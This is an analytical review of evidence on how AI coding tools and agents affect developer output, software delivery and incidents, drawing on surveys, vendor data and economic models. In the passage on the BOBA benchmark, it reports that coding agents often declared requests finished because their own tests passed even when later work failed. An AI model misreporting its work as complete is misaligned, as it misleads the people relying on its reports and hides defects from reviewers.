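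Respondents also estimate their own team's performance, and someone who enjoys working with AI may remember the past few months as more productive than they were. Because 95% of respondents used AI, the survey mainly compares heavier users with lighter ones and provides little evidence about working without AI.

Survey answers can also change for reasons that have little to do with the tools. In Atlassian's latest survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools are unlikely to have become that much worse. Developers may have stopped comparing their week with one from before AI, or Atlassian may have surveyed different people.

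Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want a finding that AI users have less stable software. It is therefore unlikely to have deliberately exaggerated the instability, but this doesn't rule out the deadline explanation.

### The 2026 report

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development*, published in April 2026, is a guide to estimating financial returns. It repeats the associations from the 2025 survey without data from a new annual survey. It describes the rise in instability as part of a temporary dip that companies should expect when they adopt AI. Two surveys with different respondents can't establish that the dip is temporary, and the instability was still present in the second.

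The report includes a worked example in which the change fail rate rises from 5% to 6%. This is an assumption that readers can replace with their own figure, and DORA did not measure it. The example company deploys 50 times a year before adopting AI and 56 times afterwards. Each failure takes four hours to repair, at $100,000 an hour:

Before: 50 × 0.05 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000

After: 56 × 0.06 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000

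Downtime costs $344,000 more. About a third of that, $120,000, comes from the six extra deployments and would arise even if the failure rate stayed at 5%. A company that deploys more often will have more failures unless each deployment becomes safer.

### CircleCI: busy branches and a flat median

CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code when developers change it. Each round is called a workflow run. Developers usually work on a feature branch, a separate copy of the code, and then merge their changes into the main branch, which the team deploys.

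For CircleCI's annual report, Powell and Schmitt (2026) and their colleagues analysed more than 28 million workflows from thousands of teams. Average daily workflow runs rose by 59% in a year. *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (CircleCI, 2026) divides this growth by branch and by type of team. Two of the figures below come from *Don't Panic* (Meiss, 2026), a conference talk about AI agents in software delivery that cites CircleCI's data, and one comes from *More code, less delivery*, Bowley's critique of CircleCI's report.

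| Teams | All runs | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | +59% | – | – |
| Bottom quarter | 0% | – | – |
| Median | +4% | +15% | −7% |
| Top 10% | – | Almost +50% | Flat |
| Top 5% | – | – | +26% |

The average can rise by 59% while the median rises by 4% because a few teams run far more workflows than the rest. Suppose nine teams each run ten workflows a day and a tenth team runs 100. If the nine teams each run 4% more workflows and the tenth runs 208, the average rises by 59%.

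Bowley doubts that the top 5% have found a better way to work. Their workflows take six seconds on average, which is too short to test much, and one team apparently runs 130,000 of them a day. One such team can distort an average but barely affects a median, so the 7% fall in the median on the main branch is more trustworthy than the 59% rise in the average.

The fall still doesn't mean that the typical team delivered 7% less software. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery report* (2026) defines main-branch throughput as the number of workflow runs, not deployments or releases. If the shop merges three finished buttons together instead of one at a time, it may trigger one run instead of three. The median can also fall because new customers join. If three teams run one, two and three workflows a day, the median is two. If two new teams join and each runs one a day, the median drops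 to one, even though no team has slowed down.

Bowley also notes that 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years. Many of the failures would have been in tests that run before deployment, where a failure can delay the payment button without any customer seeing a fault. The figure therefore isn't comparable with DORA's change fail rate.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), draws on another 22 million workflows and reports that by August 2026 success rates had recovered and teams were repairing broken main branches sooner. The median main-branch workflow ran about 1.7 times a day, as in the second quarter, while the top 5% ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1.

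The newsletter's conclusion that most teams aren't shipping any faster follows from the flat median only if runs are a good measure of shipping. Total runs could also have grown while the median stayed flat. The number of main-branch workflows active on a typical day had risen by 17% since the first quarter, compared with 40% for feature branches. If each main-branch workflow ran as often as before, total main-branch runs also rose by about 17%, perhaps because companies had started new projects.

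CircleCI sells testing services, so it has an interest in the conclusion that companies now need better testing. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the annual report, also sells help with software delivery.

### DX and Jellyfish: change over time and gaps between users

DX, which sells software for measuring developer productivity, followed more than 400 companies from November 2024 to February 2026. DX's *AI and engineering velocity* reports that AI use rose by an average of 65% and median pull-request throughput by 7.76%. DX's *AI's impact on engineering velocity is more modest than expected* gives a mean gain of 13.1%, which is higher than the median because a few companies did much better than the others. The often-quoted gain of about 10% comes from an analysis of 40 companies over the same period, summarised in daily.dev's *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x*.

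According to the slides in LeadDev's *AI in the SDLC* (2026), DX drew its sample at random and excluded companies that rewarded staff for submitting more pull requests or had known recent mergers or stock-market listings. But DX had no comparison group, so hiring or a change in the type of work could account for some of the 7.76% gain. The companies were also already using AI at the start, so the figure reflects heavier use, and the gain from starting to use AI could be larger. DX's throughput measure is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check it.

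Atlassian bought DX in 2025, according to *Companies Using DX in 2026* (Hull, 2026), published on a competitor's website. Atlassian also sells an AI coding tool, Rovo Dev, and its *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* claims that teams using the tool merge 19% more pull requests. An industry-wide gain of under 8% does little to help sell Rovo Dev, though it may help sell DX's measurements to managers who expected a larger gain.

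DX found a far larger difference when it compared individual developers instead of following companies over time. Among more than 51,000 developers in DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report*, daily AI users merged a median of 2.3 pull requests a week, 53% more than the 1.5 merged by monthly users. As with Microsoft's engineers, part of that gap probably exists because daily users spend more of their time coding.

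The same problem affects Jellyfish's finding that the heaviest adopters had twice the pull-request throughput of low adopters. That finding came from benchmark data on 200,000 engineers and 20 million pull requests. In a later edition of the benchmark, which covered more than 1,000 companies, 275,000 engineers and 90 million pull requests, the ratio was 1.7. Between the two editions, the share of the heaviest adopters' pull requests that came from autonomous agents rose from 8% to 48%.

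The multiple can shrink even if the heaviest adopters produce just as much. If they stay at 20 pull requests while low adopters go from 10 to 12, the multiple falls from 2 to about 1.7. Low adopters may well have caught up, since the median company's AI adoption rose from 63% to 74%, but the newly added companies may also differ from the old ones. Jellyfish sells a product for tracking the effects of AI, and its customers are more likely to renew if heavy adoption seems worthwhile.

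### Faros: more finished work and many more incidents

Faros, another analytics company, reports the largest gains in finished work and the largest deterioration in quality. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of customer records. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* specifies that the changes are between low and high AI adoption. The 2025 figures come from Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* and Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*.

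| Low to high AI adoption | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10,000+ developers, 1,255 teams | 22,000 developers, 4,000 teams |
| Tasks completed | +21% | +34% |
| Epics completed per developer | – | +66% |
| Pull requests merged | +98% | +16% ("merge rate") |
| Size of pull requests | +154% | +51% |
| Time in review | +91% | +442% (median) |
| Bugs | +9% | +54% (per developer) |
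| Incidents per pull request | – | +243% |
| Incidents per month | – | +58% |

The 21% and 98% figures are from Faros, though people sometimes attribute them to DORA. In 2025 Faros also found that its customers' results on DORA's measures were flat.

The two incident figures for 2026 are hard to reconcile. If incidents per month rose by 58% and incidents per pull request by 243%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half (1.58 ÷ 3.43 ≈ 0.46). Yet Faros lists the 16% rise in the merge rate as a gain in throughput. If pull requests had risen by 16% and incidents by 58%, incidents per pull request would have risen by only about 36% (1.58 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 1.36).

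Faros may have averaged each team's percentage change, as Demirer and colleagues did with developers, so a huge jump at a team that merges very little counts as much as one at a busy team. If so, the 58% is a better guide to how many more incidents companies had. Faros also cautions in *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash* that one pull request can be linked to several incidents, so the tripled ratio doesn't mean a change is three times as likely to cause one.

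Little's law, a formula from operations research, offers a check on the figures for delay:

average work in progress = average completion rate × average time to complete

Faros reports that tasks spent 225% longer in progress while developers completed 34% more of them. If developers finish tasks at the same rate as they start them, each would now have more than four times as many open at once (1.34 × 3.25 ≈ 4.4). Someone running several agents could have that many open. Tasks would then be slow largely because developers start so many, and a task could sit open for three days while an agent waits for an answer without taking three days of work.

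The review figures are also mixed. Median time in review was more than five times as long, compared with an increase of roughly 50% in the Harvard study, but teams merged 31% more pull requests without any review. They may be merging small changes unread while large ones wait.

Faros does not say in these accounts how much would have changed without AI. A team that begins a big new product may use more AI, finish more epics and cause more incidents in the same year. Faros sells tools for monitoring AI-written code and enforcing rules on it, so alarming figures on quality are good for its business. The 66% rise in epics helps its business less directly, but it is far above anything in the Harvard data, where epics rose only slightly in the August version. Splitting projects into smaller epics and Faros's choice of comparison could each explain part of the difference.

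### The typical team and the defect counts

DX and CircleCI report opposite changes for the middle of the industry. The median company in DX's sample merged nearly 8% more pull requests, while the median team in CircleCI's data had 7% less activity on the main branch. Both can be right, since a company's total can rise while its typical project doesn't change, and merging changes in larger groups reduces the number of pipeline runs. In both data sets a few organisations gained much more than the rest, so a manager who plans for the average gain will probably be disappointed.

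The conflicting findings on defects are harder to reconcile. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, with a best estimate slightly below zero, while Faros found a 54% increase in what is nominally the same measure. Chen and Stratton's result may still allow for some increase, but their best estimate is far from 54%.

The Harvard study has the stronger design because it subtracts the change at firms without agents. If developers everywhere began logging more bugs, perhaps because AI tools found them, Faros would attribute the increase to AI, but Chen and Stratton would not. But the Harvard study counts a firm as an adopter even if few of its engineers use the agent, so its results could hide damage among the heaviest users.

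Jellyfish's earlier analysis, *AI Use in Engineering Up 260% YoY*, found that bug fixes made up 8% to 9% of pull requests regardless of a company's level of AI adoption. Jellyfish concluded that quality had not suffered. But if pull requests double and the share stays the same, developers are fixing twice as many bugs. That would be compatible with some of the increase Faros reported, but not with its 29% rise in bugs per pull request.

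Averages may also hide opposite changes. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* describes some companies whose quality improved as they sped up and others whose quality got worse. If half of all companies cut their change fail rate from 5% to 3% and the rate at the other half rose from 5% to 7%, the average would stay at 5%. Faros could have more customers whose quality got worse than Jellyfish does.

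Chen and Stratton did not measure production incidents, so their results do not contradict the other evidence on them. Incidents can be far more serious than bug reports, since a bug report might concern a misaligned button while an incident might stop every customer from paying. DORA's surveys and Faros's records both point to more instability, and because they have different weaknesses, their agreement makes a real increase more likely than either source would alone. The size of the increase is very uncertain, and 58% is a safer figure to quote than 243%.

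Some of that increase would occur even if AI-written changes were as safe as any others, because a company that merges twice as many changes has to halve the share that fail to keep the number of failures the same. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to its increase in merged changes by reviewing its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo changes.

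## How large gains in coding become small gains in delivery

In studies that measured both, the amount of code grew much more than the amount of finished work. In the November version of the Harvard study, firms with agents wrote 44% more code and resolved about 14% more issues. Economists usually attribute such a gap to a bottleneck, a step that AI doesn't speed up and that limits everything after it.

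### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job:

*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *k*)

Here *p* is the share of total time the part takes, *k* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole job becomes. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of software development. Review, debugging, meetings, documentation and working out requirements take up the rest.

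Suppose a payment button takes the online shop ten hours, three of them for coding. If an agent doubles the speed of coding, the button takes 8.5 hours, and the developer can finish 18% more buttons in the same time (10 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 1.18). If the agent writes the code instantly, the button still takes seven hours, so the developer can finish at most 43% more buttons. That limit would be 33% if coding took 25% of the time, and 54% if it took 35%.

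The gain is smaller if another step gets slower. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a developer who codes twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings. If review took one of the original ten hours and now takes an hour and a half, the button takes nine hours and the gain falls from 18% to 11%.

Amdahl's law explains why a large increase in coding speed produces a small increase in finished work. It doesn't explain why code grew faster than finished work, because a developer who finishes 18% more buttons of the same kind also writes 18% more code. Explaining that difference requires a model in which the amount of code can grow faster than the output of the other steps.

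### A production function with a ceiling

Demirer and colleagues divide software production into six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage after the first combines the output of the stage before it with new work, such as checking and deciding what belongs together. They describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

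*y*ₛ = [αₛ · *y*ₛ₋₁^ρ + (1 − αₛ) · *e*ₛ^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

For pull requests, *y*ₛ is the number of pull requests, *y*ₛ₋₁ is the number of commits that go into them, and *e*ₛ is the work of turning commits into pull requests. The weight αₛ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the commits matter relative to that work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is near zero when the commits and the work are useless without each other. When σ is above 1, plenty of commits can make up for a shortage of work.

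If AI multiplies the output of the earlier stage by *A* while the work at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor *G*:

*G* = [θ · *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

The new symbol, θ, is the percentage by which output would initially rise if the earlier stage supplied 1% more.

To illustrate, take a single stage with equal weights (θ = 0.5) and the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, which makes ρ equal to −3. Let code grow to 2.8 times its old amount, the size of their combined increase in commits:

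*G* = [0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

Output rises by only 24%. As code grows further, *A*⁻³ approaches zero and *G* approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26%. The ceilings below come from the paper's appendix, and the middle column uses the same formula.

| Elasticity of substitution | Extra output from 2.8 times the code | Extra output from unlimited code |
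|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 47% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 700% |
| 1 | 67% | No limit |

Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.75 has fairly little effect on the output from 2.8 times as much code, but it raises the maximum possible output from twice the old level to eight times. Data from the first years of coding agents are therefore a poor guide to how far output could eventually rise.

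The ceiling also rises if AI helps with the later stages. In the model, the effective work at each stage is:

*e*ₛ = *B*ₛ · *h*ₛ + min(*a*ₛ, φₛ · *r*ₛ)

At each stage *s*, people spend *h*ₛ hours doing the work themselves, and AI multiplies what they get done by *B*ₛ. They spend another *r*ₛ hours reviewing AI's work. The AI produces *a*ₛ units, but only the units people have time to review count, and they can review φₛ units an hour. A large φₛ means AI work needs little checking. If it needed none, people's time would no longer limit output at that stage.

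In the one-stage illustration, a moderate improvement in review raises output far more than another doubling of code. If AI also lets reviewers get through 1.5 times as much, output rises by 80% instead of 24%, and the most that unlimited code could add rises from 26% to 89%.

### Fitting the model to GitHub

Demirer and colleagues fitted θ and σ using only the results for code completion, which helps people write lines of code but doesn't directly help with the later stages. The best fit was a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25. They used these values to predict what synchronous agents would achieve if they, too, only wrote lines. The predictions in the table come from applying their formula to the measured gain in lines.

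| Stage | Code completion, measured | Code completion, predicted | Synchronous agents, measured | Synchronous agents, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | +228% | – | +741% | – |
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

With the fitted values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, because the gain passes through five stages. Yet adopters of synchronous agents published about 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help directly at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Part of the 11-point difference may instead come from developers adopting agents when they were already busy. If agents do help at later stages, the gap between code and releases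 could narrow as they take on more of the work after coding.

The researchers call the production function highly stylised and the fitted values suggestive. The model also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but a firm with too much code to review can move people from coding to reviewing, as firms in the Harvard study did.

### How a queue turns more code into longer waits

Suppose the shop's reviewers work as one pool and a review takes an hour on average. Pull requests arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from submission to the end of the review is:

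*T* = *m* ÷ (1 − *u*)

Here *m* is the average time a review takes and *u* is the share of the time that reviewers are busy. If the average review takes one hour and reviewers are busy 60% of the time, a pull request spends 2.5 hours in the system, including 1.5 hours waiting. If 23% more pull requests arrive, reviewers are busy 73.8% of the time and the total rises by 53% to 3.8 hours, even though the average review still takes one hour.

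| Reviewers busy before | Reviewers busy after 23% more arrivals | Time in the system before | Time in the system after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 1.7 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 60% | 74% | 2.5 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 80% | 98% | 5 hours | 62.5 hours |
| 90% | More than they can handle | 10 hours | Keeps growing |

The 53% is close to the 49% increase in review time in the August version of the Harvard study, but the starting point of 60% is assumed, and 40% or 80% would give a very different answer. The illustration mainly shows that a modest rise in submissions can cause a much larger rise in delay.

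However, a queue only delays pull requests as long as reviewers can keep up, so it doesn't explain the missing finished work on its own. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* applies Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, a management theory which holds that speeding up a step other than the bottleneck does not raise the output of the whole process. In this queue, faster coding stops raising output only once reviewers are busy all the time.

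### What worse drafts add

Chen and Stratton's model includes the quality of drafts, whereas Demirer and colleagues' formula for *G* treats 2.8 times the code as more code of the same quality. Demirer and colleagues use φₛ to account for AI work that needs a lot of checking, but only at the stage where AI does the work. In Chen and Stratton's model, a poor draft can create more work for the reviewers who receive it, which can cause a bottleneck.

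Suppose the shop's reviewers have 100 hours a month and each review takes one hour. If they return 13% of pull requests for changes, they approve 87 a month. If that share rises to 25%, roughly what it was after firms in the August data adopted agents, they approve 75. That is 14% fewer, no matter how many more pull requests developers submit.

Draft quality may also help explain why resolved issues rose by only about 14% in the November results that Woodruff reports, even though code rose by 44% and the labour spent on review by 43%. In a production function like Demirer and colleagues', raising both inputs by that much raises output by about the same amount, whatever the elasticity. In the illustration, 143 hours of review at the higher return rate would produce about 108 approvals, 24% more than the original 87. Worse drafts could account for a large part of the shortfall, but not all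 of it. Longer reviews, or delays in design, testing and deployment, might account for the rest.

Separate evidence suggests that agents' drafts are worse. Barnett followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from the same open-source projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. If 10% of human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of agent ones would. Agents wrote 69.6% of the fixes to their own work, so people did less of the repair than the odds suggest. A company that reviews every change would still have to review those fixes.

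### Longer code for the same function

Some of the gap could exist even without a bottleneck. If an agent uses 200 lines to build a button that a person would have built in 100, the line count doubles but the number of features delivered stays the same.

Longer code explains little of the Harvard result, because the average pull request grew by only about 6%. It also doesn't explain the larger gap between the 36% rise in pull requests and the 14% rise in resolved issues.

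Wordy code could explain much more of the GitHub result, where lines rose far more than commits. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that it may inflate the counts of lines and files, but point out that it doesn't inflate commits, pull requests or releases. They add that the gain also shrinks from stage to stage with code completion, where the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. That second argument is weaker, because a developer can easily accept a needlessly long suggestion.

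Wordy code also matters for the estimated elasticity, because the fit starts from the 228% rise in lines. Starting from commits instead, the gain from code completion falls from 36% to 10% over three stages. An elasticity of 1, at which the formula becomes *G* = *A*^θ, can reproduce that fall with a θ of 0.68:

1.36^(0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68) ≈ 1.10

This version overestimates the gain in pull requests, but so does the original. At an elasticity of 1, there is no ceiling on output. The GitHub data therefore show clearly that gains shrink on the way to a release. But the estimate of 0.25 and the resulting low ceiling depend heavily on how much the extra lines are worth.

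### Time spent on other work

Developers may also spend the time they save on something nobody counts. In an earlier post on coding assistants, Chen and Stratton measured productivity as the share of a worker's monthly tasks completed within ten days. Adoption raised that share more for tasks that suited AI than for other tasks. If assistants helped developers finish tasks sooner but firms didn't resolve noticeably more issues, some of the saved time probably went to something other than resolving issues.

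The time saved on coding doesn't seem to have gone into planning or strategy, because the mix of tasks in Jira barely changed. But Jira records wouldn't show if an engineer tested a button more thoroughly without opening an issue, or went home earlier.

For agents, the best evidence on where the time went is the shift in labour from coding to review. This supports the bottleneck explanation, because developers spent the reallocated time dealing with the extra code. More thorough testing could still be part of the answer, and customers might benefit from fewer faults even if the number of features stayed the same.

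### Benefits that arrive late

Code may not reach customers until months after it is written. In the GitHub data, commits jumped as soon as developers adopted agents, while releases rose gradually, as one would expect if publishing takes time. The Harvard estimate for resolved issues rose between August and November, which also fits a delay but could have other causes.

A delay of a few weeks can't explain most of the GitHub gap. The gains of 109% in commits and 20% in releases were both measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. If publishing lagged behind coding by two months, the gain in releases should have been much closer to the gain in commits by then. A company that takes a year to finish a large product could have a longer lag, so delay is a better explanation for the Harvard firms than for small public projects.

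### Deciding what to build

*The Bottleneck Moved* (2026) is a first-person account by someone who writes specifications for software engineers. One specification listed twelve text replacements across seven files and stated exactly what to leave alone. An engineer merged the change and had it running in a test environment in under two hours. The engineer then had time for more work, but the writer had no other equally detailed specification ready and could not produce one for each of roughly 68 feature requests.

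This is one person's experience with a very small change, but the problem is probably common. The news report *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark in which 11 models worked in a simulated software company. In each of the 101 assignments, the requirements were scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflicted. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that checked whether their changes worked, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. The same agents could be much more useful if someone collected the requirements first, but that takes time.

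In the Harvard data, pull request submissions rose by more than a third and waits for review grew by more than half. A shortage of decisions about what to build doesn't fit this pattern well as the main explanation for the small gains in delivery, because developers should then have submitted few additional pull requests and reviewers should have had time to spare. Vague instructions could still contribute by producing drafts that reviewers send back. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* recommends detailed specifications partly because they should reduce both the amount of code and the number of defects that reach reviewers.

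### Reorganising around AI

All these limits assume that a firm keeps roughly the same process after it adopts agents. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of what happens when the process changes. In the short run, job boundaries, skills and wages are fixed, and AI only speeds up steps within existing jobs. In the long run, a firm can let AI carry out several consecutive steps as a "chain", with a person checking only the final result. A longer chain needs no extra checks but is more likely to fail.

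Suppose an agent plans a payment button, writes the code and writes the tests. A person takes ten minutes to check the work, whether the check covers one step or all three. If the work fails the check, the agent repeats it and a person checks it again.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Checking time with a check after every step | Checking time with one check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75 minutes | 156 minutes |
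| 90% | 33 minutes | 14 minutes |

The shop should check every step when it uses the less reliable agent, but with the better one it can remove two checks and save more than half of the checking time. Small improvements in AI may therefore change little until one makes a different way of working worthwhile and productivity jumps. The theory gives one reason why the benefits of a new technology can arrive late, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

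The assumption that a final check takes no longer when it covers more steps is optimistic for software. A reviewer may need much more time to find a fault in a large change when nobody has checked its parts, and a missed fault can spoil later work.

*Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA; Gupta, 2026) tested this second problem with ten coding agents and 280 chains of 20 requests from real open-source projects. The agents completed 95% of the requests when given each one separately, but only 51% when each built on the last. They often declared a request finished because their own tests passed, and the next request then failed about twice as often. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Telling an agent once that its work was wrong and letting it retry raised completion from 51% to 59%. Firms that remove checks now would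 therefore need another reliable way to find mistakes, such as better automatic tests.

A firm can also reorganise without giving up human checks. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises using smaller teams, which spend less time coordinating, and moving people to merging, releasing and maintaining software. If the shop has ten developers and its releases are waiting for approval, two of the developers might contribute more by learning to review code for the payment system than by writing more of it.

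## Where the studies agree and where they conflict

The table's last column gives the main reason each estimate may differ from the effect on a typical developer who uses the tool, and whether the estimate is likely too high or too low.

| Study | Tools | Data from | Comparison | Measure | Estimate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Code completion | Spring 2022 | Freelancers, at random | Time to write a small web server | −56% | Task suited the tool: gain too large |
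| Cui and colleagues | Code completion | About 2023 | Company developers, at random | Pull requests | +26% | One trial left out: gain probably too large |
| Paradis and colleagues | Completion and requested edits | June–July 2024 | Google engineers, at random | Time to add a logging service | −21% | Google tested its own tools: gain possibly too large |
| Demirer and colleagues | Code completion | 2022–23 | Similar developers a year earlier | Pull requests; releases | +11%; +10% | Adoption at busy times: gain too large |
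| Chen and Stratton, August | Assistants | To March 2026 | Firms yet to adopt | Lines; pull requests | +12%; +5% (neither significant) | Some engineers didn't use them: gain too small |
| Becker and colleagues | Chat and early agents | February–June 2025 | Same developers' tasks, at random | Time per task | +19% | Experts in familiar code: gain too small for others |
| METR follow-up | Agents | Late 2025 | Same developers' tasks, at random | Time per task | −18% (returning); −4% (new) | Developers held back tasks: gain too small |
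| He, Miller and colleagues | Cursor | Adoption mostly August 2024–March 2025 | Similar open-source projects | Lines; commits | +29%; +3% | Some projects probably stopped using it: gain too small |
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent | About 2025 | Eight organisations without Cursor | Merged pull requests | +39% | Tiny comparison group: direction unknown |
| Demirer and colleagues | Synchronous agents | February 2025–March 2026 | Similar developers a year earlier | Lines; pull requests; releases | +741%; +65%; +20% | Busy times and averaged percentages: gain too large |
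| Chen and Stratton, August | Agents | To March 2026 | Firms yet to adopt | Lines; pull requests; resolved issues | +30%; +23%; above 12% ruled out | Some engineers didn't use them: gain too small |
| November revision (Woodruff) | Agents | To August 2026 | Firms yet to adopt | Lines; pull requests; resolved issues | +44%; +35.7%; +13.7% | Same as August |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents | Early 2026 | Microsoft engineers who used neither tool | Merged pull requests | +24% | Engineers already had AI: too small as a gain over no AI |
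| DX | All AI tools | November 2024–February 2026 | Companies' own past | Pull-request throughput | +7.76% (median) | No comparison group: direction unknown |
| Faros, 2026 | All AI tools | Two years of records | Low and high AI adoption | Tasks; merge rate | +34%; +16% | Busy teams may use more AI: gain too large |
| Anthropic | Claude | 2024 to mid-2026 | Company's own past | Lines merged per person per day | 8 times | Longer code, no comparison group: gain much too large |

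### More code from agents, less of it delivered

Two of these studies measured assistants and agents by the same method, and both found that agents raised coding output more. In the Harvard study's August version, pull requests rose by 5% after firms adopted assistants and by 23% after they adopted agents. In the GitHub study, commits rose by 36% with code completion and by 109% with synchronous agents.

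The GitHub comparison exaggerates the difference because different people adopted the two kinds of tool. Demirer and colleagues report that the code-completion subscribers had averaged about 18 commits a week beforehand and the agent adopters about six. Less active developers gain more in percentage terms, so agents would have looked better even if they were no more useful. The busiest quarter of agent adopters, with 21 commits a week, are closer to the code-completion subscribers. Their commits rose by 62%, still well above 36%.

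Both studies also found that the gain shrinks as work moves toward delivery. In Faros's 2026 report, by contrast, completed tasks rose by more than the merge rate did, the reverse of its 2025 result. A change in Faros's customers or in how it counts merges seems a more likely explanation than such a large change in software development within a year.

### Two similar ratios

Dividing the percentage gain in delivery by the percentage gain in pull requests gives a pass-through of 0.38 for the Harvard firms and 0.31 for the GitHub developers. The result changes a great deal with a different starting measure or a different tool.

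| Data | Gain in coding output | Gain in delivery | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, November, agents | Pull requests +35.7% | Resolved issues +13.7% | 0.38 |
| GitHub, synchronous agents | Pull requests +65% | Releases +20% | 0.31 |
| Harvard, November, agents | Lines +44% | Resolved issues +13.7% | 0.31 |
| GitHub, synchronous agents | Lines +741% | Releases +20% | 0.03 |
| GitHub, code completion | Pull requests +11% | Releases +10% | 0.91 |

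The similarity between the first two ratios is suggestive because the studies differ so much. One compares private firms with other firms in the same months, while the other compares developers on public projects with those of a year earlier. If review and other human work hold back about two-thirds of the extra pull requests in both settings, the ratios should be roughly this size.

The ratios could also be similar by chance. In the November version, the interval for resolved issues runs from about zero to an upper limit of 27% to 30%, so the Harvard ratio could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8. The August data gave a best estimate of no more than 0.26 (6 ÷ 23).

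The two ratios also measure different things. One release can include any number of resolved issues, so the number of resolved issues can double while the number of releases stays the same.

The two estimates in the GitHub study's ratio come from different sets of developers. The pull request estimate covers about 49,000 adoptions, and the release estimate covers about 14,000. Developers who already published releases may have gained more or less in pull requests than other developers.

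Subtracting the gains of Docker adopters from both commits and releases, to account for busy periods, halves the pass-through from commits to releases, from 0.18 (20 ÷ 109) to about 0.09 (8 ÷ 86).

Pull requests vary in size. Jellyfish's *Early adopters are having success with autonomous agents* reports that developers' agent-assisted pull requests were 12% smaller than their others and typically changed one file instead of three. Jellyfish thinks teams were giving agents small, well-defined jobs. A team that split the same code into pull requests 12% smaller would submit about 14% more of them (1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14) without finishing any more work, so its pass-through would be zero even with no bottleneck. That probably didn't happen at the firms in the Harvard study, where lines of code grew slightly faster than pull requests.

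A post on the blog Muratbuffalo objects more broadly to the GitHub study's sequence of stages, arguing that programming isn't a conveyor belt and that a single commit often alters fifty files. The post still finds the sequence useful for showing where people delay the work. That seems right. The ratios are reasonable evidence that most of the percentage gain is lost before delivery, but a manager shouldn't use 0.38 to forecast how many features will ship next year.

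### 30% or 741% more code

The largest apparent conflict is between the 30% rise in lines at the Harvard firms and the 741% rise among GitHub developers. Part of it arises because Chen and Stratton count whole firms, including engineers who never open the agent. If users and non-users normally write the same amount, then:

gain for the firm = share of engineers who use agents × gain per user

If half the engineers use agents and each writes 60% more code, the firm writes 30% more. But a gain of 741% per user would average out at 30% only if 4% of engineers used agents. Jellyfish's benchmark put AI adoption at 63% to 74% in the median company. That figure covers all AI tools, but if two-thirds of engineers used agents, a 30% average would mean a gain of 45% per user. Including non-users in the average therefore matters when estimating the effect on an individual, but it explains very little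 of the gap between 741% and 30%.

A firm's total output also reflects the time its engineers lose to colleagues' use of AI. If one engineer at the online shop writes 60% more code and another gives up a day's coding each week to review it, the firm gains less than the first engineer does. The GitHub study would count only the first engineer's increase.

The averaging explains much more. The 741% gain is an average that counts occasional and full-time programmers equally, and developers in the middle of the distribution gained only about 220%.

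Company engineers also resemble the busier GitHub users more than the average one, so the studies may not conflict on commits. The most active tenth of synchronous-agent adopters made 12% more commits, and in the separate analysis the busiest quarter made 62% more. The Harvard estimate of 20% lies between these figures, as does the 30% per user that it implies if two-thirds of engineers used agents.

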